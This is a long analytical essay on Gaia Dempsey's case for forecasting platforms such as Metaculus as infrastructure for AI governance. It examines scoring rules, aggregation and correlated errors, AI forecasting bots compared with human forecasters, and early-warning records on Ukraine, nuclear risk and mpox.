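# Gaia Dempsey's case for forecasting as infrastructure for AI governance

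## What Dempsey proposed and where she said it

Gaia Dempsey is a technology entrepreneur who ran Metaculus until April 2024. Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that collects probability estimates about future events from thousands of people, combines them, and tracks who was right. Dempsey argued that such forecasts should be a public resource for institutions facing hard problems, and she counted the arrival of very powerful AI among the most important of those problems. Her argument is relevant to AI governance (the laws, institutions and company practices that steer AI's development and use) because the people who govern AI often have to plan for systems that don't exist yet.

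Dempsey's argument is spread across two letters to the Metaculus community, a mission statement, a podcast and an interview. She seems never to have set it out in one place, and most of what she said in these sources is about forecasting in general.

### From augmented reality to Metaculus

Dempsey came to forecasting from augmented reality. The Org's *Gaia Dempsey* lists her as a co-founder of the augmented-reality company DAQRI, as the founder of 7th Future, a consultancy on the ethical use of new technologies, and as an innovation fellow at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

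Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in 2015. Dempsey joined them in 2019, according to Global Guessing, a podcast on geopolitics and forecasting. She became CEO sometime between the start of 2020 and 22 May 2021, when Global Guessing introduced her in that role. Metaculus's announcement of her appointment is undated, but it must be from 2020 or later, because in it the president of the board wrote that she had spent more than a year with the team, first as an adviser and then as "prime mover on the pandemic project".

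Deger Turan succeeded her. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, reports in *Vehbi Deger Turan* that he had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed a platform to improve communication between under-resourced communities and the officials who serve them.

### How a forecasting platform works

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. *Forecasting Newsletter 2020 05* (Sempere, 2020) listed a typical one: whether Russia and the United States would begin formal negotiations before 1 October 2020 on extending, changing or replacing New START, the treaty that capped their long-range nuclear weapons. The deadline is clear enough, but the word "formal" leaves it unclear whether a day of exploratory talks between envoys in August would count. Whoever writes the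 question has to settle such cases before the forecasting starts, and should also name the source to use for resolving disputes.

Any Metaculus user can propose a question, which moderators review before opening it. Forecasters enter a probability for yes-or-no questions and a range of values for questions about a number or date. They argue in the comments and revise their estimates as news comes in. Software combines all the entries into an aggregate forecast, which is a single probability or distribution. Once the facts are known, someone applies the written rules and declares the outcome. This step, called resolution, makes scoring possible. After many resolutions, a reader can also check the platform's calibration, meaning whether events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

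Platforms also have to stick to questions that can be resolved. Nobody could resolve a question about whether AI will be "dangerous" by some year. The question has to be about something observable, such as a count of reported incidents or a score on a named test, and that may miss much of what made people worry.

### Her texts in order

Dempsey's earliest statement as CEO is her May 2021 interview with Clay Graubard and Andrew Eaddy, the hosts of Global Guessing. According to their summary, she saw augmented reality and forecasting as sharing the aim of human augmentation, or using technology to extend what people can do. This is a thin basis for a theory of governance, but it shows that she started with tools for human judgement, which is also how she later described Metaculus.

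A year later, in the spring of 2022, Dempsey had a mission statement for Metaculus. The company would build "epistemic infrastructure" that the global community could use to "model, understand, predict, and navigate" its most important and complex challenges. Epistemic infrastructure was Dempsey's term for shared tools and institutions that help people form accurate beliefs about the world. "Navigate" is the most important of the four verbs because it makes the company's success depend on people using its forecasts to make decisions, as well as on the forecasts being accurate.

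Funding for the larger mission arrived at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works closely with the foundation Good Ventures, recommended a $5.5 million grant to improve the forecasting platform and the services around it. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* dates the grant to May 2022, though Dempsey later placed it in the summer. Open Philanthropy expected the improvements to give itself, its grantees and many others better tools for planning, such as how to reduce extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. It therefore had AI in mind from the start of the expansion, some months before Dempsey announced a team for AI.

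Dempsey made that announcement in the most important text for her case, a letter Metaculus published on 12 September 2022. She reported that the platform had passed a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions. She also announced a new legal form for the company, named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its four main areas, and devoted the rest of the letter to AI.

Dempsey's review of 2022, which followed in January 2023, mostly describes work Metaculus had already done. She reported 13 new tournaments, more than 1,000 aggregate forecasts and a doubling of the staff. Metaculus had also recruited over 30 candidates as Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track record and pays to work on chosen questions. Most of the projects she described dealt with the war in Ukraine, COVID-19 and mpox.

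The fullest account of her reasons is an undated interview, FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*. It took place a few weeks before a climate tournament that FAS and Metaculus ran together, in 2022 at the earliest, since the interviewer mentioned the team of 30 Pro Forecasters. Dempsey started from the scientific method. She said that people should trust a theory more when it correctly predicts the result of an experiment, and that Metaculus applies the same principle to society and public policy. She called predictive accuracy "the gold standard" for a valid explanation of anything.

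That last step isn't justified, because a forecaster can do well by knowing how often similar events have happened, without knowing why they happen. A war or the arrival of a new AI system also can't be repeated the way a laboratory experiment can. A good record does support the more modest claim that the same person's or crowd's next forecast on a similar subject deserves some trust. A regulator will usually want an explanation too, and in the report on nuclear risk in Ukraine that Dempsey described in her review, the Pro Forecasters gave their reasons along with their numbers.

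### What she meant by infrastructure

Dempsey told FAS that Metaculus was "kind of like infrastructure" because it let thousands of people work together and pool what they knew. In her letters she used the word for more than the website, naming three activities: providing forecasts as a public service, maintaining a global community of forecasters, and supporting research on forecasting.

As a public service, Metaculus made aggregate forecasts on important topics open to everyone and offered them to nonprofits and government partners. It also provided a track record for each forecaster and for the community as a whole. During 2022, it worked with the physicist Max Tegmark's project Improve the News to embed forecasts in over 800 news articles. For research, it gave academics access to data and wrote papers with them, including one on mpox in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

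The community matters to the argument because it stays in place between crises. A ministry that wants advice on a sudden problem would normally have to find experts, agree on terms and wait for a report. Metaculus was able to open a forecasting tournament 48 hours after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because the forecasters, software and scoring were already there.

Then there is the charter. Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stated public benefits alongside the financial interests of its owners. According to the letter on the Metaculus site, the charter commits the company to three things:

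- fostering the forecasting community and the community of researchers who study forecasting;
- informing the decisions of "stakeholders who are serving the public good";
- widening public access to forecasts of public interest.

Dempsey promised an annual report on all three duties, which are real but loose. As she listed them, they set no standard of accuracy and no minimum number of free forecasts, and they do not oblige any public body to read what Metaculus produces. The company also remained a business that offered shares, and Dan, its new chief technology officer, advertised equity to recruits under the same charter.

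In 2022 Metaculus built private spaces where organisations could forecast confidentially, and it set up a review process for infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Both make sense for work on nuclear war or engineered pathogens, and would for some questions about AI, but they mean that citizens may never see the forecasts most useful to a government. The comparison with infrastructure is even weaker on funding, because Metaculus's expansion depended heavily on one philanthropic grant, whereas taxes and tolls pay for roads year after year.

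Dempsey's model differs from ordinary expert advice mainly in its source of authority. She described Metaculus to FAS as a network of "citizen scientists" in which an analysis earns trust by proving accurate, regardless of its author's position. An expert who writes a single report for a minister can call something "likely", and usually nobody checks later whether it happened. A forecaster on a platform has to give a number, can change it when the evidence changes, and builds a scored record across questions. Dempsey still wanted experts involved. Metaculus worked with epidemiologists at the University of Virginia and with the nuclear security specialist Peter Scoblic, and some of its reports presented specialists' views alongside those of Pro Forecasters.

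Betting markets are a closer comparison to Metaculus. In a market on future events, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. In its pandemic newsletter of May 2020, which Sempere quoted, Metaculus advertised the benefits of such a market "without the actual betting". (The phrase may predate Dempsey's appointment.) Forecasters on Metaculus stake their reputation and compete for points and some prizes. This makes distant questions more practical. One of the 2022 tournaments, on data from the website Our World in Data, covered periods of up to 100 years, and few traders would lock up money for that long. But the incentive is weaker than in a market, which can pay someone with rare knowledge far more. All 13 tournaments of 2022 together offered $77,500, about $6,000 each, so Metaculus depends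 on people who would forecast largely out of interest.

### What she said about AI

Dempsey's main statement on AI is two paragraphs in the September 2022 letter. She described "navigating the future of transformative AI" as one of the most important challenges of the time. She did not define transformative AI, but the term usually means AI with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution. She wrote that AI development promises "both enormous risks and opportunities for society", and that Metaculus would build a team dedicated to AI forecasting to help people through this "crucial period".

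The plan was specific about staff. Lawrence Phillips, until then a senior machine learning engineer at the company, became AI Forecasting Lead. Dempsey said he was hiring two analysts and another engineer and would soon publish a detailed roadmap. Metaculus had earlier advertised for someone to drive a "comprehensive AI forecasting agenda" and for an analyst to manage projects with partners in government.

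The best source on the team's daily work is another job notice, again in the company's words and not Dempsey's. Recruits would write questions, run tournaments, work with Pro Forecasters and build quantitative models of AI progress. Metaculus wanted them to share the results with AI researchers, other forecasters and "key decision makers". The company did not specify in the notice who those decision makers were or what they would do with the forecasts.

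One project from 2022 came closer to an actual governance problem. Metaculus worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation in California, to look for useful points of intervention in the nuclear relationship between the United States and China. Dempsey said the work focused especially on the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. The report combined the views of nuclear and policy specialists with those of Pro Forecasters. Dempsey wanted forecasting to inform people who already had a decision to make, and this project is a good example.

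Dempsey made a general case for forecasting and applied it to AI governance, a field she thought especially important. None of these texts contains a detailed scheme for regulating AI. She did not propose an agency, a licence or a limit on what developers may build, and she did not say which public body should consult forecasts or how high a probability should be before it acts.

Dempsey has made no known public statement on AI governance since she stepped down. Her me.sh profile, *Gaia Dempsey*, lists her as a board member and special adviser at Metaculus and a board member of the Effective Institutions Project. A similar-sounding idea came from Metaculus under her successor, in *Predictions as Public Works Project*. Chevalier wrote it with input from Turan, and was franker than Dempsey had been about how hard newcomers find it to use a forecast.

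Her argument has three claims, and one can fail even if the others hold. A platform with an excellent record on routine questions may still miss a sudden change, and a government may get a timely warning and do nothing about it.

1. Forecasts can be made reliable. Scoring teaches individual forecasters what they have overlooked, and aggregation cancels out many of the errors that remain.
2. Forecasts can warn early. Dempsey described Metaculus's work on nuclear risk in Ukraine as an "early-warning system", and she presented the mpox forecasts as a help to public health at a time when data were sparse.
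3. Forecasts can improve decisions. This is her boldest claim. Ahead of the climate tournament she told FAS that forecasts of what would happen with and without a given policy would make the relative value of the options "unmistakably clear".

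## How scoring and aggregation are meant to produce calibrated forecasts

Dempsey claims that forecasts can be made reliable by giving forecasters feedback through scores and by aggregating their forecasts. She told FAS that Metaculus combines "statistically independent" forecasts so that "errors cancel each other out", and gives more weight to people with a record of accuracy. She compared the result to a neural network, with scores and prizes as the reward.

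The argument for scoring is fairly sound, but the argument for aggregation assumes that forecasters are independent, and people who read the same news and each other's comments are not.

### What calibration leaves out

Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, an analysis from September 2026, reports that about 70% of the questions on the platform's main feed resolve No. Someone who entered 30% on every question without reading any of them would therefore have nearly perfect calibration. But ten forecasts of 30% wouldn't help a minister decide which of ten possible crises to prepare for. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

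The Brier score measures both skills at once. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The person who enters 30% everywhere averages 0.21, so a score of 0.21 on questions like these shows only that the forecaster knows the base rate.

### Why honesty pays

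The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but enters p. The score this person should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the squared gap between p and q depends on the entry, and it is smallest when p equals q. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, an honest entry has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30.

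The leftover term, q(1 − q), comes from the event's uncertainty, and forecasters cannot remove it through skill. This makes Brier scores on different sets of questions hard to compare.

A scoring rule can seem plausible and still reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster enters 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while one who falsely enters 5% scores 0.80.

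Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. This matters most for very unlikely events.

In late 2023, while Dempsey was still CEO, Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores built this way. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. The Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question, which largely corrects for some questions being harder than others. Both scores are averaged over the question's lifetime, so forecasters score higher if they are right early.

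Since March 2024, a forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money has increased with the square of their total Peer score. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a short tournament, the rule rewards some gambling, because a very high total wins a disproportionately large prize and a negative total costs the forecaster no money.

The feedback Dempsey describes also takes many resolved questions to become informative. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a Baseline score of −132, whether they overlooked something or were just unlucky, and one score can't show which. For questions about AI in the 2030s, the results will come too late for anyone to learn much from them.

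### The two aggregates

The Community Prediction, one of two aggregates Metaculus computed in Dempsey's time, is a median that favours recent forecasts. The software keeps each person's latest entry, numbers the entries from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest entry counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. The median limits the influence of outliers, and the weights help the aggregate respond to news.

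Dempsey described the Metaculus Prediction to FAS. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then extremised the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1 to correct for averages being too close to 0.5. But Metaculus hid this number until a question closed. Until then, it showed visitors the Community Prediction, which gave equal weight to forecasters who had updated at the same time, whatever their records. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, seven months after Dempsey left, and now relies on the Community Prediction.

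The weighting made little difference overall. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108.

### The track record

The Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction differed much more on AI questions than across all topics. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) reported scores from the platform's track-record page as of 13 March 2023. The Community Prediction had a mean Brier score of 0.126 across all topics and 0.237 on AI, while the Metaculus Prediction had 0.120 and 0.168. A separate calculation in the same analysis, using a somewhat different set of questions, gave the Community Prediction 0.151 on 1,374 questions and 0.230 on 33 about AI. Entering the base rate for every AI question would have scored 0.232, so on this evidence the Community Prediction was barely more accurate than that.

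Metaculus replied later in 2023 with a wider sample of 64 yes-or-no questions on AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Both scores are better than chance but well short of the general record. Metaculus suspected that AI questions were harder, and its simulation showed that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated on AI. On 88 AI questions about numbers and dates, the Community Prediction's average error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for a flat distribution over the permitted range. The flat distribution is easy to beat, since few people would think every date in a range equally likely.

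The headline score also depends on when forecasts are scored. The 0.126 is an average over the whole time each question was open, while scoring the same record at resolution gives about 0.092. The 0.126 is the worse score, but it is more relevant to a government that needs warning a year ahead.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that, across all topics over five years, roughly half of the observed frequencies fell within a 90% interval around the ideal line, and it presents this as a strong calibration record. If the interval really is 90%, half is a poor result, because about nine in ten should fall inside. The paper may have given the wrong interval, since Metaculus used 50% intervals in its 2023 analysis of AI questions and also found about half inside, as expected with good calibration.

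The timing of resolutions can also bias a forecasting record. A question about whether something will happen before 2040 can resolve Yes next year but can't resolve No until 2040, so the resolved questions include too many surprisingly early events. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found 35 of these events in Metaculus data, 1.7% of the sample. Including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The effect is probably larger for AI, where many questions have distant deadlines.

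### Do the errors cancel?

Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance s², and any two of their errors have correlation r. The variance of the crowd's average error is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding forecasters shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by n. Suppose 100 people make forecasts with errors that are typically 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.02, which is the cancellation Dempsey described. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.11, roughly what three independent forecasters would produce, and adding a million more people would barely change it.

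US forecasts of COVID-19 show how large the loss can be. The ensemble combined many research groups' models, and *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) puts its improvement over a simple baseline at 34%, compared with 97% if the models had been unbiased and had independent errors.

Forecasters on Metaculus can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They read the same newspapers, start from the same historical comparisons, and often rely on the same few experts on AI. They can also see each other's work.

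Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the site's comment threads as a feedback loop in which forecasters learn from each other. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones, but once the prediction is visible, anyone can copy it.

Discussion can make each forecaster more accurate but the crowd's forecast less accurate, because it can make people's errors more correlated. In an invented example, 100 people have a typical error of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors before discussion, which gives the crowd's forecast a standard error of 0.066. Discussion cuts the typical error to 0.15 but raises the correlation to 0.3, so the crowd's standard error rises to 0.083. A good comment thread may well be worthwhile anyway, but individual scores would show only that each person had improved, not that the crowd's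 forecast had become less accurate.

Weighting forecasters by their record reduces the influence of careless ones, and a formula fitted to past results can correct a steady bias, such as a habit of overrating change. Neither can correct a new mistake that the best forecasters share. Dempsey's statement that the weights control for "cognitive biases across a population" is therefore true only of biases that differ between people or appear in past results.

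*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, compared the full crowd with groups of its 5 to 30 top forecasters on up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions. The small groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and even removing the worst forecasters made the aggregate slightly less accurate. The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters instead of excluding any, mostly did best.

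### Bots against people

Dempsey described a machine whose working parts were people. Since she left, AI forecasters have come close to matching the best of them.

Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of Pro Forecasters since the third quarter of 2024. In the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions and took the median of their forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The Pros had three days and could discuss each question among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

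The head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The score is negative when the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
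| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%, small enough to be due to chance. The Pros still won on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

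ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. It mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. But the institute had last polled its superforecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. It planned another round of polling for autumn 2026.

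The Metaculus Cups are open contests in which people and bots answer the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. He works with Preseen, but he was cautious about the standings and compared them to exhibition results. Luck strongly affects results over fifty questions. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were there again in midsummer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

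Metaculus reports a narrow human lead and the Forecasting Research Institute reports likely parity, but neither found a statistically significant difference, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Metaculus tested the bots against a live team of Pros who could talk to each other, a harder opponent than an extrapolated median from 2024. Many ForecastBench questions reward looking up data, where software has an advantage. Its July results also cover newer systems than the Metaculus tournament, which ended in April. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to earlier parity headlines and argued for combining superforecasters with AI, though the company has a commercial interest in superforecasters.

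### What is left for the crowd

Near-parity between AI and human forecasters already weakens one of Dempsey's arguments for a standing community, that it is ready when needed. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast on respiratory infections that took five minutes and cost $8, where a team of human superforecasters might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. A ministry could now get hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon, perhaps including conditional ones.

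People still choose the questions and settle disputed outcomes, and their forecasts provide a benchmark for the bots. Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, which preserves a separate human estimate. That estimate is most useful if humans and bots make different mistakes.

Bots seem to make many of the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By the formula above, 100 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

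The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two models that both reasonably forecast 70% share a large error if the event doesn't happen. The human figures come from earlier research, and the three models are old and had no access to search. Still, the best bots of 2026 also rely on a narrow range of models. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4.

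Adding more bots to a team soon stops improving its score. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. Metaculus attributes this mainly to the weaker bots added as a team grows, but shared errors would also limit the gains.

Better weights can recover some of the loss. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined 15 models using weights learned from 160 older questions, then tested the combination on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination beat each individual model and every simple average. This method in effect applies Dempsey's weighting by track record to AI models.

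Adding a human crowd to a bot team could improve the forecast more than adding a second bot team, even if the crowd were less accurate. Suppose the bot team has a standard error of 0.10. Averaging it with an equally accurate bot team reduces the standard error to 0.094 if the two teams' errors have a correlation of 0.77. Averaging it instead with a human crowd whose standard error is 0.12 reduces it to 0.089 if the crowd's errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the bot team's.

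The 0.3 is an assumption and may be too optimistic. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT, human errors varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors, although he had only five topics to compare. De Neufville also notes that top forecasters now use AI for research. Spiro looked for signs that the models had shifted the Metaculus community's forecasts towards their own biases and found none in 179 questions. But his test compared forecasts from before November 2022 with those from early 2023, when few people routinely used chatbots, and it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

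## Early warning and the problem of unprecedented events

Dempsey's claim that forecasts can give early warning rests mainly on three cases from 2022: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the risk of nuclear use in the war that followed, and the mpox outbreak. Metaculus gave useful warning of the invasion. Its mpox forecasts were mixed, and nobody can tell whether its nuclear forecasts were good. The worst AI risks are most like the nuclear case because they also lack a series of past events to check forecasts against.

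### How a standing forecast could warn

A ministry that wants warning of a disaster first needs indicators, smaller events that would probably come before it. Someone turns each indicator into a forecasting question and keeps it open for months or years. When the combined forecast moves sharply, an analyst finds out why. A jump from 5% to 15% may justify calling in specialists, even though it doesn't show that the disaster is coming.

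*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using clusters of indicators. Each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with the others, so that it adds new information.

If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and an indicator is five times as likely to appear when the disaster is coming as when it isn't, seeing the indicator should raise the estimated chance to about 9%. An indicator that is equally likely in both cases should leave the estimate unchanged, however alarming it looks. For a disaster that has never happened, someone has to use judgement to estimate how much more likely the indicator is when the disaster is coming.

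### The invasion of Ukraine

According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the community put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine in 2022 at 35% on 12 December 2021. The forecast rose to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February. The full-scale invasion began on 24 February. A government watching the question would have seen a risk of about one in three ten weeks before the invasion and a better-than-even risk five weeks before.

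The January figure is the most impressive, because many commentators put the risk lower at the time. By mid-February the warning was easy to get elsewhere. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, from about a week before the invasion, lists the evidence forecasters were using, including Russian units moving into attack positions, embassies leaving Kyiv, and President Biden's statement that he was "convinced" Russia had decided to attack. That week the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by track record, stood at 65% and the Community Prediction at 79%, so the weighting made this forecast worse.

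Dempsey wrote that the community had accurately predicted the war, but a forecast of 52% would have looked almost as accurate if Russia had not invaded. The crowd's next big forecast was wrong. *Ukraine 4 Prediction Market Movement Modeling* reports that on 3 March Metaculus gave a 60% chance that Kyiv would fall that month, and Russia never took the city. The crowd did correct itself quickly. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) lists a forecast that Kyiv would fall by April, which dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks.

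Dempsey's review of 2022 doesn't name any government or aid agency that acted on the invasion forecast.

### Nuclear use

In March 2022 Metaculus asked 13 Pro Forecasters to estimate nuclear risks for the rest of the year. By 24 March their median forecasts were 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 1% or less for a nuclear detonation in Ukraine, and 11% for any Russian nuclear detonation, including a test. None of these events happened in 2022. For every question except the one on full-scale war, the lowest possible entry was 1%, so forecasters could not distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 0.9% chance in their answers.

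The early-warning system Dempsey described was a second project, Red Lines in Ukraine. Peter Scoblic wrote its 21 questions about steps that might change the odds of Russian nuclear use, such as the United States announcing that it would supply ATACMS, a long-range missile. Metaculus' *Red Lines in Ukraine* (2022) explains that each question implies another about how likely Russia is to use a nuclear weapon if the United States takes that step.

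Metaculus acknowledged that forecasters might disagree even about the direction of the change. One might think new missiles would shorten the war, while another might think they would corner Putin. A yes on such a question can serve as a warning only after someone has answered the conditional question. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by the time the project ended in January 2024, but almost any sensible forecaster would have considered that the most likely outcome.

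Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an estimate by US intelligence agencies in autumn 2022. The agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently led American officials to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The encirclement never happened, so nobody can score the forecast.

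Dempsey said Metaculus designed its infohazard review in response to the war. Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021) reports that the company made the tournament private after the invasion while it reviewed its security, and reopened it in June. The caution was reasonable, but it closed a public source of warnings for about four months just as public concern about nuclear war was rising.

### The mpox outbreak

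Metaculus opened its first mpox questions on 19 May 2022, within two weeks of the first reported case in London. Dempsey co-authored two papers on the forecasts with McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues. *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, covers 686 predictions from the first six days. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) is a later evaluation.

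The table compares the early forecasts with what happened. The worldwide totals come from Ilic, Zivanovic Macuzic and Ilic's *Global Outbreak of Human Monkeypox in 2022* (2022), and the US case count comes from Asterisk's *Modeling the End of Monkeypox*.

| Question | Crowd's forecast, 19–24 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Infections worldwide in 2022 | 51% for 1,000 to 10,000; 46% for more | Over 62,000 by 19 September |
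| Deaths worldwide in 2022 | 59% for 100 to 1,000; 23% for more | 20 by 19 September |
| US cases by 1 July | 56% for 10 to 100; 37% for 100 to 1,000 | 563 by 3 July |
| US states with a case by 1 July | Median fell from 35 to 14 | 27 by 28 June |
| WHO emergency declared in 2022 | Fell from above 80% to about 25% | Declared on 23 July |

The crowd tended to underestimate how far mpox would spread and overestimate how many people it would kill. It also moved away from the right answer on whether the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare an emergency. One week before the declaration, an equally weighted average of the forecasts gave it only a 40% chance. The Community Prediction reached 60%, according to Metaculus' *Will WHO declare the spread of monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* (2022). A separate crowd on the platform INFER also missed it. INFER's forecast of a new WHO emergency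 never rose above 46% and ended at nearly 30%, according to Burton's *Monkeypox* (2022).

The later evaluation, which covers 1,275 forecasts from 442 people, is more favorable to the crowd. The combined forecast beat three simple statistical models at two to eight weeks ahead, but at one week ahead, a model that assumed no trend did better. McAndrew and colleagues chose the models as basic points of comparison, so beating them is a modest achievement. Some of the success may also have come from the entry form. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, which stretched people's ranges towards high numbers, perhaps further than they intended. The ranges also included impossible values. A week before the deadline for Canada, the crowd gave a 10% chance that the country would have 38 cases or fewer, when it already had 260.

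Neither paper reports that a health agency acted on the forecasts. The 2024 paper concludes that human judgement could help in outbreaks, "but only after intense efforts" to fix problems like these.

### Why scoring fails for rare events

Mpox at least produced case counts every week. For a rare disaster, even a perfect scoring rule has almost nothing to work with.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. On any one question, the 3% forecaster scores 0.0008 worse if the event doesn't happen and 0.0392 better if it does. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.004, ten times the average gap. The number of independent questions needed for the gap to reach two standard errors is therefore

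n = (2 × 0.00398 / 0.0004)² ≈ 400.

About four of those 400 events would happen. The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem, since it would need about 580 questions by the same test. Yet a government could justify spending about three times as much on prevention if the probability were 3% rather than 1%.

When events are rare, the lowest forecast usually scores best over a short series. If 30 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that none will. In that case, someone who forecast 0% every time scores better than anyone who gave higher probabilities. A forecaster with a good record may therefore be someone who ignores rare dangers.

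Forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe don't have even a short series of past events to work from. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that it is much of a guide, partly because Japan didn't know the weapons existed. Extinction forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who predicted it. Scores can be calculated only if people survive, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% forecast on the question "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The 168 forecasters may have answered honestly, but the scoring rule gave them no incentive to do so.

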